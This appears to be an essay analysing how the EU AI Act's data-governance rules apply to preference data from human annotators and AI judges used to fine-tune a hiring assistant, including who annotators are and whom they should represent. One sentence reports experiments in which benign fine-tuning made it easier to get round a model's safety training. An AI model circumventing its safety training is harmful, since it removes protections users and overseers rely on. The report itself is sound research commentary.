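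It is unclear whether paragraph 6 fits such a system. The paragraph clearly makes sense for programs that reason from encoded knowledge and logical rules, which the Act also defines as AI, because they have no training data. But a hiring assistant built on a large language model depends on extensive training by another company. If paragraph 6 covers it, the article's main requirements would not apply to some of the systems that depend most on training data. The European Commission's summary of the article does not resolve this, because it overlooks the exception and applies the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems", even where there is no training.

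Other provisions support the narrow reading. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to cover data labelling and any other operation on data performed "before and for the purpose of" putting high-risk systems on the market. A laboratory's annotators who compared poems and cooking advice were not doing so for the purpose of marketing a hiring assistant. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe labelling procedures, and also how the provider used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties. The drafters seem to have expected companies to say which model they had used and what they had done to it, but not to reconstruct how the laboratory's annotators worked.

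The broad reading is somewhat closer to the wording of Article 10, but the narrow one is much easier to apply. Authorities may well adopt the narrow reading, if only because the broad one would immediately put most hiring tools in breach.

Article 25 is supposed to help companies get information from their suppliers, but its strongest rule has a limited scope. It applies when somebody changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants. That person becomes the provider, and the original provider has to cooperate. Since the July amendment, Gardhouse and colleagues explain, cooperation includes three things:

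- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If "training data" is read broadly, documentation "sufficient to assess compliance" should include something about the people who ranked the chatbot's answers. But the original provider doesn't have to supply any of this documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement in a laboratory's terms can therefore help keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class and also release the laboratory from the duty to cooperate.

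The rule on changed purposes also refers to AI systems, not models, so a company that takes only the model and builds its own software around it has not changed the purpose of an existing system. It has to rely on the Annex XII information and on paragraph 4 of the same article, which requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on information, access and assistance. The Act provides for voluntary template terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not published any. A small recruitment firm that asks a large laboratory for the make-up of its annotator pool has few ways to insist, and the laboratory can cite trade secrets.

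### Three groups of people behind one hiring assistant

Suppose the recruitment company builds its assistant on a laboratory's model. Three groups of people have judged its answers. When the laboratory trained the model, its annotators ranked answers to all kinds of questions. Recruiters then compared assessments of candidates, and the company used DPO to fine-tune the model on their rankings. A panel rated the assistant's assessments shortly before launch.

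It is unsettled whether Article 10 applies to the rankings made by the laboratory's annotators, since only the broad reading covers them. If the company had only written instructions for the model instead of fine-tuning it, paragraph 6 would give it a further argument for excluding the rankings.

The company could not prove compliance in either case, because it did not choose the annotators and has probably never seen their rankings. The laboratory could supply the evidence if it has kept records, but Article 10 doesn't bind it on the facts of this case. The national authority can request the laboratory's fuller documentation, so it may know more about the data than the company it is inspecting.

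The company must still deal with bias in the model. Article 9 requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights, and the checklist by Punzi and colleagues lists biases in a third party's model among these risks. The company could feed in invented applications that differ only in the candidate's sex or age and compare the assessments. Such a test can show that the assistant marks women down after a career break, but not whether the laboratory's annotators, the original text or something else is responsible.

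Article 10 almost certainly applies to the recruiters' rankings, because the company used them to fit the parameters of its own high-risk system, and both the narrow and the broad reading include fine-tuning data. It would probably still apply if the company had used RLHF instead of DPO. The company can also prove compliance if it planned for this when it hired the recruiters, since it holds the rankings and the instructions and can record who the recruiters were. If a vendor supplied the recruiters, the contract should oblige the vendor to pass on that information. Article 25(4) may require such an agreement, since recital 88 includes model training and testing among the services that suppliers provide.

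Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a general-purpose model, though that is very unlikely here. Afdideh and colleagues report that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used in the original training. If the recruiters made 30,000 comparisons between two assessments of 1,000 words or word pieces each, the data would contain 60 million words or word pieces. A laboratory that trained its model on 15 trillion would have used 250,000 times as much text, and computing power grows roughly in line with the amount of text. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have objected that some techniques change a model's behaviour substantially with very little computing power. Preference training on a small data set seems to be one such technique. But the threshold matters only for the duties of model providers, and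 the company must meet Article 10 as the provider of the hiring assistant regardless of how much computing power it used.

Good fine-tuning data alone do not show that the finished assistant is sound. Hermanns and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell what a fine-tuned model retains from its earlier training. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data made it easier to get round a model's safety training. The recruiters' rankings could therefore leave the laboratory annotators' biases in place, or weaken a useful habit those annotators had taught the model, such as refusing to guess a candidate's religion.

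If paragraph 6 covers companies that only write instructions for a model, it also creates an awkward incentive, because a company that pays recruiters to correct the model's judgment takes on more duties than one that doesn't. Punzi and colleagues partly address this with a checklist question about whether the company considered a version with training and why it decided against it.

Article 10 very probably applies to the panel's ratings as testing data. The panel is the only group for which fine-tuning makes no difference, because even a company that relies on paragraph 6 has to meet the data rules for its tests. The company can also prove compliance, because it chooses the panel and runs the test itself.

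But the answer depends on how the company uses the ratings. If the panel confirms that a finished assistant performs as expected, its ratings match the definition of testing data. If the company uses them to choose between five versions of the instructions, they look more like validation data, since the instructions are a setting that the company tunes. If the company fine-tunes the model, Article 10 would cover the ratings either way. If it doesn't, paragraph 6 leaves out validation data, so the article would cover ratings from a panel that approved the finished product but not those from the earlier panel that shaped it. Ratings that a company collects after launch are not testing data, because the definition covers only testing done before the system goes on the market.

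A company might also argue that the applications it fed into the assistant are the testing data and that the panel's ratings are only the test's result. This argument fails if the panel scored the candidates in advance and the company compared the assistant's scores with theirs, because recital 67 explicitly includes labels. It is slightly stronger if the panel judged the assistant's output afterwards. Even then, the company would rely on those ratings to show that the assistant works, and it would be strange if the rules on testing data ignored them.

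The checklist by Punzi and colleagues shows what compliance might involve for such a panel. A handful of its 488 questions on the high-risk requirements concern the people who annotate test data. They cover how the company selected the annotators (for example, for AI literacy or knowledge of the field), whether they were employees or outsiders, whether the process brought in "a variety of perspectives", and how the company dealt with disagreement between them. The questions on representativeness concern the applicants in the test data and their sex, age, disability, ethnicity and education. The checklist has no legal force, but it goes further on annotators than AESIA's guideline does.

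### When a model does the ranking

With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a pool of annotators. Article 10 still applies to the comparisons if they train a high-risk system, because the definition of training data doesn't specify where the data must come from. A hiring company that had a model pick the better assessment in each of 30,000 pairs would have to examine those picks for bias, as it would the recruiters' choices. It would also have to explain its design choices, which should include the judging model and the principles it gave that model.

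It is harder to say how "sufficiently representative" applies when a model replaces the human annotators. The assessments can still cover a suitable range of candidates. But if the phrase also requires the annotators to resemble some population, a model has no age or nationality to compare. This part of the duty might then lapse, and a company could avoid deciding whom its recruiters should represent by replacing them with a model, at under a cent per comparison.

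The alternative is to look for the people behind the judging model, since its developers probably trained it on human preferences. A reward model also judges answers, and the case for treating rankings as training data in RLHF was that people's choices reach the finished system through it. If one intermediate model does not break the connection, it is not obvious why another should. But the connection becomes very weak, because the judging model may have learned from a third model, and its annotators may have ranked answers for a different company years earlier.

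The words "for the purpose of" in Article 17 suggest a reasonable limit to the duties. Annotators who train a reward model for a hiring assistant are working towards that product, and the provider can choose and question them. The provider usually has no access to annotators who once helped to train a general-purpose judge, and they were not working towards the hiring assistant. On this interpretation, the duties would cover people's rankings in the usual form of RLHF but not the rankings used to train an off-the-shelf judge, though the judge's own choices would still be subject to bias examination.

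Official guidance hardly addresses the question. AESIA suggests that people check a sample of automatic labels. This would bring back a small group of human judges, whose corrections would be training data if the company trained on them. Punzi and colleagues come closest to a test for the judge itself. Where a third party's model annotates the test data, their checklist includes what documentation the company has obtained about how the model transforms the data, and whether the company has assessed the risk of errors and "representational distortions". The documentation a company could obtain would depend on what the model's developer was willing to share. The company could test for distortions on its own by giving the judge pairs of assessments that differ only in the candidate's sex and counting how often it prefers each one.

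## Who the annotators are and how they are chosen

A company that hires recruiters to rank its assistant's answers can record who they are, but outsiders depend on what a laboratory publishes about its annotators. The most detailed public accounts date from 2020 to 2022, when developers still described their annotators in research papers, and some of these accounts cover only a few dozen people.

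### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic hired some people on Upwork but relied mostly on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Anthropic published about 160,000 of these workers' comparisons. The figures below for Anthropic's workers come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what five large developers have disclosed about their preference training.

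| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, one person each from seven other countries | All in the US |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White (several answers allowed) | 68% White |
| Age | 74% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 89% with a degree | More than 70% with a degree |
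| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% non-binary or other | Almost evenly split between men and women |
| Agreement with researchers | Loose minimum of 75% to be hired | No minimum; about 63% when measured later |

The InstructGPT percentages look more precise than they are, because 22% is four people. Fourteen respondents were under 35, so the share among all contractors could be anywhere from 35% to 88%, depending on the ages of the other 21 or so. No respondent reported an EU nationality. Chalkidis gives the 53% as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia, but the survey question was about ethnicity.

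OpenAI checked how closely applicants agreed with its researchers. It also had applicants write replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a loose minimum of 6. Finally, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about, because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but, "for legal reasons", could not hire by demographic criteria. These self-assessments are a weak substitute, since people can feel confident about groups they know little about. A provider that wants its annotators to match a population may face the same legal obstacle.

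Anthropic invited US workers with MTurk's "Masters" qualification and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It reviewed the quality and variety of those 20 workers' writing and kept a list of the ones it liked. It did not filter workers by agreement. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers better. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for fewer checks.

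Anthropic had good reason to distrust agreement scores. When it asked workers to review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to score lower because choosing between two answers was harder. A filter based on agreement would have penalised them for taking on harder material. But the group of workers was very small. If 20 people made 80% of the 160,000 published comparisons, each made about 6,400 on average. Choosing workers for their writing also probably favours the well educated.

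Neither company claimed to have a representative pool. Ouyang and colleagues called theirs "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. They also reported that, to save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so nobody can tell whether a second contractor would have chosen differently.

These pools also influenced other companies' models. Chalkidis reports that Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 partly on Anthropic's published comparisons and on the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had released in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues report that the people who made the OpenAI comparisons were "more likely to be White and American". A developer that reuses public preference data also inherits any skew in the pool of people who produced it.

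### How selection changes a pool

A developer narrows its pool of annotators as soon as it chooses a vendor and the countries to recruit in. Anthropic tried international workers on MTurk but went back to US workers because spot checks suggested that the international workers' data was considerably worse. It did not study this systematically, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from carelessness and how much from unfamiliar English or opinions. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, one of its models replied with US law and US opinion polls. The researchers thought this was probably because US workers had trained it in English.

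Language tests narrow the pool further. According to Chalkidis, Meta tested the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, though it is unclear whether the people who ranked answers took the same tests. Some language testing is sensible, because an annotator who misreads an answer cannot judge it, but it also tends to remove people with less schooling, who are already scarce in these pools.

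For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had 324 US workers try to provoke a model into harmful answers, then compared the workers with the US Census. White people made up 79% of the workers and 75.8% of the population, but 66% of the workers had a college degree, compared with 32.9% nationally. A provider that checked only ethnicity would have missed the larger gap. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google's researchers compared their raters with the people who would use the chatbot and found that raters aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented, which they attributed to how they had recruited them.

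AESIA proposes gold-standard questions, which are test questions with known answers, but these can screen out careful people. Suppose the recruitment company gives applicants 20 pairs of assessments. In 12 pairs, one assessment contains a plain mistake. The other eight depend on whether a career break should count against a candidate. Two applicants each get 11 of the 12 factual pairs right. One agrees with the company on six of the other eight pairs and scores 85%, while the other agrees on three and scores 70%. If the minimum score is 75%, the company hires only the first, although both were equally careful. It could avoid this by testing applicants only on the 12 factual pairs.

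Developers can also remove annotators after the work is done. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. This changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency seems a fairer reason to drop someone than disagreement, since contradictory answers are poor evidence of anyone's view. But the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so removing them shifted the results as well as reducing noise. A provider that filters its annotators should therefore compare the rankings before and after, even if its criterion has nothing to do with opinions.

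Pay affects how much each annotator contributes and can affect who is recruited. About half of Anthropic's 30 or so regular workers came from MTurk, which paid by the task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic could pay by the hour. The MTurk workers took on more work and had a reason to finish conversations quickly, and they usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. On average, each therefore contributed about four to six times as many comparisons as an Upwork worker. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a public data set, made without Anthropic's involvement, for which the vendor set hourly rates from $28 to $90 according to education and country. At those rates, one annotator at the top costs about as much as three at the bottom, so a provider with a fixed budget has a financial reason to recruit fewer people from the expensive groups.

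Anthropic noted that its pool of annotators changed during the project. A survey taken at one point may therefore not describe everyone whose choices went into the model. If people who find abusive text upsetting leave sooner, the later rankings will come from those who tolerate it better. A provider could check for this by recording when annotators leave and comparing their choices with those of annotators who stay.

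Even in a well-recruited pool, a few people can produce much of the data. OpenAI used 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searched the web to answer questions, and the five busiest provided about half of the data. In Anthropic's red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks. The census comparison above counts each worker once, so it gives little idea of who made most of those attacks.

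Providers that want to show their pool is representative should report shares of comparisons as well as shares of people, because a few annotators can make many of the comparisons. Suppose a pool has 20 women and 20 men. If the five busiest annotators are all men and make half of the comparisons, and the other 35 people share the rest equally, women make only 29% of the comparisons despite being half of the pool. Such a heavy concentration is avoidable. In the data set with the $28–90 rates, the busiest of 3,603 annotators completed 249 conversations, against a median of 26.

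### What developers disclose now

Developers have published much less about annotators since 2022. Chalkidis went through the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba up to September 2025 and found no information on the make-up of the pools behind recent models. The gaps differ somewhat by company:

- OpenAI added nothing about how it hired or selected annotators in its documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5.
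- Meta described its tests for Llama 2 but gave no number of annotators and no demographics, and published nothing further on the subject for Llama 3 or 4.
- Google wrote that it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" for Gemini, without making clear whether these included rankings. It disclosed nothing about annotators for Gemma, its open models.
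- Alibaba disclosed nothing about hiring, selecting or preparing annotators for its Qwen models.

Anthropic has kept a short statement about its crowd workers since Claude 3 in 2024. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, quotes the version in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In it, Anthropic writes that it works with data work platforms to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and keep to safe practices "regardless of location". The statement confirms that people still choose between its models' answers, but it is a commitment about how the platforms treat workers and doesn't give their number, countries, ages or levels of education. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers, which is brief because it begins on the same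 page as the sections before and after it.

A recruitment company that builds on Claude can learn from the Opus 4.8 statement that the model has human annotators, but not whether any of them live in Europe. It cannot infer this from 2022 figures either, because those describe the annotator pools for models that are now several generations old, and current pools may be broader or narrower.

Chalkidis thinks three reasons for the decline in reporting on human feedback matter more than the obvious one of commercial secrecy: developers now write mainly about reasoning and other new capabilities, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they use much more AI feedback. He also objects that the lack of reporting hides the annotators, whom journalists have found in many countries, mainly poorer ones.

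Disclosure was low even before the decline. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the first edition of the index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, found in October 2023 that every company it assessed was opaque about data labour. The second edition, in May 2024, brought some new information, but much of it was companies clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

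### Experts instead of crowdworkers

As models answer harder questions, general crowdworkers are less able to tell which answer is right. In 2022, Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. WebGPT was an early case of developers using more educated annotators. Its contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree because the work was demanding, with each comparison taking about ten minutes. For the same reason, doctors are now a better choice for judging medical answers, and programmers for judging code. Vendors charge more for annotators with more education, so developers can buy this kind of knowledge.

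Using experts as annotators makes the rankings more accurate but the pool less like the public. Whether that is a loss depends on what they are judging. Coyne argues that expertise qualifies someone to judge a matter of fact, while a poll of the community's views requires no qualification. Three cardiologists can judge better than 300 members of the public which of two answers gives a safe dose. They have no such advantage in deciding how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that an illness is fatal, and patients may well disagree with them. If the cardiologists rank whole answers, each ranking combines both judgments.

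The same problem arises with the recruitment company's own annotators. Experienced recruiters know what a job requires, which helps the company show that its data are relevant under Article 10. But they have spent their careers hiring on behalf of employers, and a pool of only recruiters has nobody judging from an applicant's position. The company could ask recruiters which assessment describes the candidate's skills correctly and ask a wider group which one treats the candidate fairly. That would cost more, and the company would have to decide how to combine the two sets of answers.

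### AI feedback and the people behind it

According to Chalkidis, Meta wrote in 2024 that most of the training data for Llama 3 was "model-generated". That data includes more than comparisons of outputs, so the statement does not show how many human rankings remain.

With AI feedback, any claim to represent people has to rest on the principles the developer gives the judging model. Anthropic made such a claim when it based part of Claude's constitution, a written list of principles, on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It called the declaration "one of the most representative sources of human values we could find", because people from different legal and cultural backgrounds drafted it and all 193 UN member states have ratified it at least in part.

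The argument has some force because governments from every continent have endorsed the declaration, and no annotator pool has comparable backing. But general principles settle few comparisons on their own. A ban on discrimination does not determine whether an assessment that calls a career break "a point to explore at interview" is worse than one that leaves it out. To compare them, the judging model has to rely on what it learned earlier, partly from people's rankings.

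AI feedback can make a data set look much broader than it is. An AI judge trained on the choices of 20 people can produce a million comparisons in their place.

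## Choosing the population the annotators should represent

OpenAI's researchers said their InstructGPT contractors did not represent the people who would use the models or the people the models would affect. These two groups overlap a good deal for a chatbot but hardly at all for a hiring assistant, which recruiters use and which affects applicants. A pool of annotators could closely resemble the recruiters and look nothing like the applicants, so anyone who calls a pool representative needs to say whom it represents.

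The Act doesn't settle which population annotators should represent. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists "sufficiently representative datasets" among core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. Scientists are often no clearer. Rudolph et al. (2022) complain that health researchers call samples representative without making clear which population they mean. They propose that a study is representative if its estimate, or the interpretation of its results, carries over to a target population. For preference data, that suggests asking whether the company would have got roughly the same split if it had asked everyone in the population to compare these two assessments.

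### The word in statistics and in politics

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the use of "representative sample" in four papers of 1979 and 1980. *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions in them, all in common use. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, explain six, and four of those would lead a company to recruit quite different annotators:

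- a miniature, in which each group has the same share as in the population
- a sample without selective forces, meaning that nothing favoured some people over others
- coverage, which takes in every relevant group, whatever its share
- typical cases, where a few ordinary members stand for the rest

Some writers use "representative" as praise, with no reasoning behind it. Kruskal and Mosteller preferred authors to use the word loosely and then state exactly how they drew the sample.

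A miniature and a pool with good coverage can be hard to reconcile. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring coverage by entropy:

C = −Σ s_i log s_i

Here s_i is the share of the pool that belongs to group i. Take a religious minority that makes up 5% of a country. With natural logarithms, a pool in which it also has 5% scores 0.20, a pool in which it has 20% scores 0.50, and an even split scores 0.69, the maximum for two groups. The score therefore rises as the pool moves away from the country's real proportions toward an even split, so a company would be wrong to offer a high score as proof of a faithful miniature. A company could make this mistake because the word is used in both senses. Of 108 papers that introduced new data sets at a machine learning conference in 2021, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that 66 used it in the sense of coverage and 15 in the sense of a miniature, while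 ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

Politics has its own senses of the word "representative". *The Pluralistic Field and the Sample*, a 1924 text by the sociologist Franklin Giddings, includes both a truthful image of something and "an agent, deputy or substitute" for others among the word's meanings. A member of parliament is a deputy whom voters authorise and can dismiss, and she need not resemble them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin linked "representativeness" to the other sense, standing for people by being like them, as Chasalow and Levy explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021). George Gallup conflated the two senses when he sold opinion polls to Americans in the 1930s and 1940s. He presented polls as referendums by sample that restored the common man's voice, although respondents had no control over how anyone used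 their answers.

Article 10 concerns representativeness in the statistical sense. It covers the properties of data sets and does not give annotators a mandate to speak for the public. A company that says its annotator pool gives the public a say in its product is making a political claim that goes beyond the Act.

### What the annotators are there to do

Which sense a company needs depends on what it wants from its annotators, and the three roles that Coyne distinguishes lead to different pools.

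If annotators are there to apply the designers' own judgment, it doesn't matter whether they are representative. Designers who think an annotator got a case wrong have no reason to defer to the annotator, and a cross-section of the public would apply the designers' judgment less faithfully.

If annotators supply evidence about facts, the company needs people who can tell what is true. If two assessments differ on whether a candidate holds a forklift licence, anyone who can read her certificate can settle it. Adding annotators also helps, as long as each is right more often than not and they make their mistakes independently. If three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right 78% of the time. This reasoning, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, fails if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, because 20 recruiters who all misread the same foreign certificate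 are no better than one.

The annotator pool should be diverse because similar people can share blind spots. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see things that outsiders miss. A deaf applicant may notice that an assessment has treated a request for written contact as poor communication. The company needs someone in the pool who will notice this, regardless of what share of the population is deaf.

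Proportions matter when annotators' answers are used as evidence of a community's views, though Coyne allows that a few people who are good at judging what others think might replace a pool that mirrors the community. Random selection helps get the proportions right, but a company can also match the pool to the community's known characteristics or weight the answers afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues say that people often answer without holding an opinion or make one up from cues in the question, and that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training. The choice of population cannot fix this, so even a perfectly representative pool might give answers that reflect no view anyone in the community holds.

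Annotators have authority if the company should follow their choice because of who they are, even when it thinks they chose badly. A single hired annotator has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if the group is selected randomly or is representative of the population, and the company agrees to be bound. He sometimes asks for both, and the case for random selection seems stronger than the case for representativeness alone. Nobody elected the annotators, and if the company picked them by hand, even to perfect quotas, it could have picked people likely to agree with it. Screening them for agreement with staff would destroy their independence, so Coyne regards authority and extension as incompatible. He also warns that a company can advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, which appears to shift responsibility for harm away from the company.

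### Six candidates

The developer itself is the easiest population to consult. Coyne argues for this choice on the grounds that a company has a reputational interest, and perhaps a free-speech interest, in how its model talks to people, and that a company that follows its own judgment remains responsible for the results. The second argument adds little under the AI Act, which makes the provider responsible for compliance whatever role its annotators played. Under Article 10(2)(d), a company could state that its rankings measure its own policy. It could then argue under paragraph 3 that only the candidates in the assessments need to be representative, and under paragraph 4 that its staff know the setting. This reading is tenable but offers no protection against discrimination. A company's policy cannot make a discriminatory preference lawful, and annotators hired because they think like the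 staff are unlikely to notice what the staff have missed.

Users know what the output is for. A recruiter can tell whether an assessment helps to decide whom to interview, while a pool without recruiters might reward well-written assessments that don't help with that decision. Paragraph 4 gives some support for choosing users, because the "functional setting" of a hiring assistant is a recruiter's daily work. Paragraph 3 supports it less, because it concerns the applicants rather than the recruiters. (When a chatbot advises the public directly, the user is often also the person affected.) The case for users is weakest when their interests conflict with those of the people they judge. A recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon benefits from any quick reason to reject a candidate, but a bad reason harms the candidate.

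The text therefore best supports choosing annotators to represent the people the system is used on, even if paragraph 3 may only require the data to describe them, not to contain their opinions. These people suffer from the system's mistakes and know things about their own lives that a recruiter has to guess. But they may prefer flattering assessments, though less so when judging strangers' applications.

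Deciding who these people are is harder. An employer whose advertisements have put off people over 50 for years will have few of them on its list of past applicants, and an annotator pool matched to that list would repeat the exclusion. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers paid Black customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. The insurers relied on mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Their opponents replied that figures from the slave era could not represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures. A company also has to decide whether to count people or applications, since someone who applies for 60 jobs appears 60 times in the records. Paragraph 3 refers to persons, which suggests counting each applicant once.

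The public where the system is deployed includes people missing from the applicant records, such as those who have given up applying. The argument for consulting the public is that a hiring system applies a society's standards of fair treatment, which belong to everyone who lives under them. Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the characteristics of the geographical setting, but it does not require polling the people who live there. Much of the public will also have no experience of the job, and a majority may hold a prejudice that discrimination law exists to restrain.

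"The place" is also hard to define if a company sells across the EU. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so a proportionate pool of 1,000 annotators would include one from Malta. If the pool instead had equal numbers from each country, a Maltese resident would count for roughly 150 times as much as a German one.

Under what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, people should have a say in whatever affects them, so everyone affected worldwide has a claim to be represented. The principle is most persuasive for a general-purpose model with users in nearly every country, but Article 10 mostly does not cover such models. For the hiring assistant, it makes the small but useful addition of applicants who live abroad. Someone in Morocco who applies for a job in Spain is a person in relation to whom the company intends the system to be used, and paragraph 3 contains no condition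 about residence. Beyond the applicants, the principle has no obvious stopping point, because a hiring decision also affects the candidate's family, the other candidates and the town the candidate leaves. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Borges in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents all of humanity and finds that only the world itself would do. A pool of annotators proportional to the world's population would draw about a third of its members from India and China, and few of them would know the Spanish setting that paragraph 4 requires the data to reflect.

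Experts' knowledge helps to make data relevant and accurate, but it doesn't make the data representative. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the difference with the history of US crop statistics. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to estimate the local harvest, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they were better at estimating than other farmers. By the 1920s the figures had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and the department began to ask farmers only about their own farms. It then mattered a great deal whether the farmers it asked resembled other farmers, because each farm was now treated as an example of farms in general.

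Recruiters are likewise reporters when a company asks them what a warehouse job requires, and examples when it asks which assessment they prefer. Other experts may be worth adding. Chasalow and Levy point out that protecting people's rights can take specialists, such as legal advocates, who don't belong to the group they work with. An employment lawyer, for example, is more likely than most applicants to recognise indirect discrimination.

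### Three pools for one hiring assistant

Suppose the recruitment company sells its assistant for hiring warehouse staff in Spain. It can afford 40 annotators and considers three populations. The figures below are invented, but differences of this kind are plausible.

| Members of a pool of 40 | Recruiters | Applicants | Working-age public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Have a degree | 34 | 6 | 16 |
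| Born outside Spain | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Have been out of work for six months or more | 6 | 22 | 14 |

All 40 then compare two assessments of the same candidate. One includes a warning to the employer about a gap in her career, and the other leaves the warning out. Assume that 80% of people who have had a long spell out of work prefer the version without the warning, and 40% of the others do. The version without the warning gets 46% of the recruiters' votes, 62% of the applicants' and 54% of the public's.

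If the company keeps only the majority's choice, recruiters teach the assistant to include the warning and applicants teach it to leave the warning out. If it keeps the shares, the Bradley–Terry formula converts them into a difference in reward of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share preferring the version without the warning. The difference is −0.16 for the recruiters, +0.49 for the applicants and +0.16 for the public. No one in these pools was careless or dishonest; the company decided the outcome when it chose the population. If it mixed the three pools, it would still have to choose their proportions.

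For judgments about how an assessment treats a candidate, the text of Article 10 favours choosing annotators who represent the applicants. A company could add some members of the public to stand in for people who no longer apply.

### When demographic traits say little about opinions

A common objection is that matching a pool to the population on age, sex and nationality doesn't make it think like the population. Such matching depends on how closely those traits correlate with the thing to be measured. In a teaching example in Chasalow and Levy, a researcher who knows the lengths of people's left arms can estimate the average length of their right arms by picking people whose left arms are close to the average, because the two lengths are closely correlated. Assuming a straight-line relationship, the share of the variation that a trait accounts for is the square of its correlation with the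 thing to be measured. A correlation of 0.95 accounts for 90% of the variation, and a correlation of 0.2 for only 4%. If age has a correlation of 0.2 with people's choices about career breaks, a pool that matches the population's age bands perfectly leaves 96% of the variation in those choices unaccounted for.

One reply is to match annotators to the population on better traits. *Sample representation in the social sciences* argues that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features, and for this question past unemployment is probably more relevant than date of birth. But a company has to know which features matter before it has collected the rankings it needs to find out.

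Another approach is to select people at random. A 1959 statistics textbook, quoted by the polling firm Langer Research, made random selection a condition of being representative. Margaret Hogg, an early advocate of random sampling quoted by Chasalow and Levy, explained that a researcher can compare a sample's known traits with a census, but only random selection justifies inferring that the sample also matches the population on traits nobody has checked. This argument is weaker for annotation, because people selected at random can still refuse weeks of paid ranking, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse on these unchecked traits.

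Even a trait that predicts opinions poorly can be worth recording. Discrimination law protects people by sex, age and ethnic origin, and a company can only find out whether women in its pool rank assessments differently from men if it has enough of both and knows each annotator's sex. Finding no difference is also useful for its bias examination. The objection does apply to a company that matches its pool to a census and concludes that it has captured public opinion.

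### Small groups at high risk

If 2% of applicants for warehouse work are deaf, a proportionate pool of 40 annotators contains one deaf person. If three annotators, drawn at random from the pool, compare each pair of assessments, that person will see 7.5% of the pairs, and the other two annotators can outvote them every time. Deaf applicants are the group most likely to be harmed by a remark about "communication", yet proportionate representation gives them almost no influence on the results.

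A company could give every group the same number of places instead. Chasalow and Levy report that Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji use the term "user-representative" for data sets with equal representation of each distinct subgroup of users. With two groups, deaf and hearing, 20 of the 40 annotators would be deaf. That many are hard to recruit and probably more than the company needs.

Between the two lies a pool weighted by risk. Each group's share of the pool is

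s_g = p_g × w_g / Σ(p_h × w_h)

where p is a group's share of the population, w is a weight for how badly the system could harm its members, and the sum runs over all groups. If deaf applicants have a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 1, their share rises from 2% to 17%, or about seven people in 40. The 10 is a judgment, and the company would have to defend it, for instance with complaints from deaf candidates or the results of earlier tests. Paragraph 3 seems to leave room for all this, since it does not mention proportionality.

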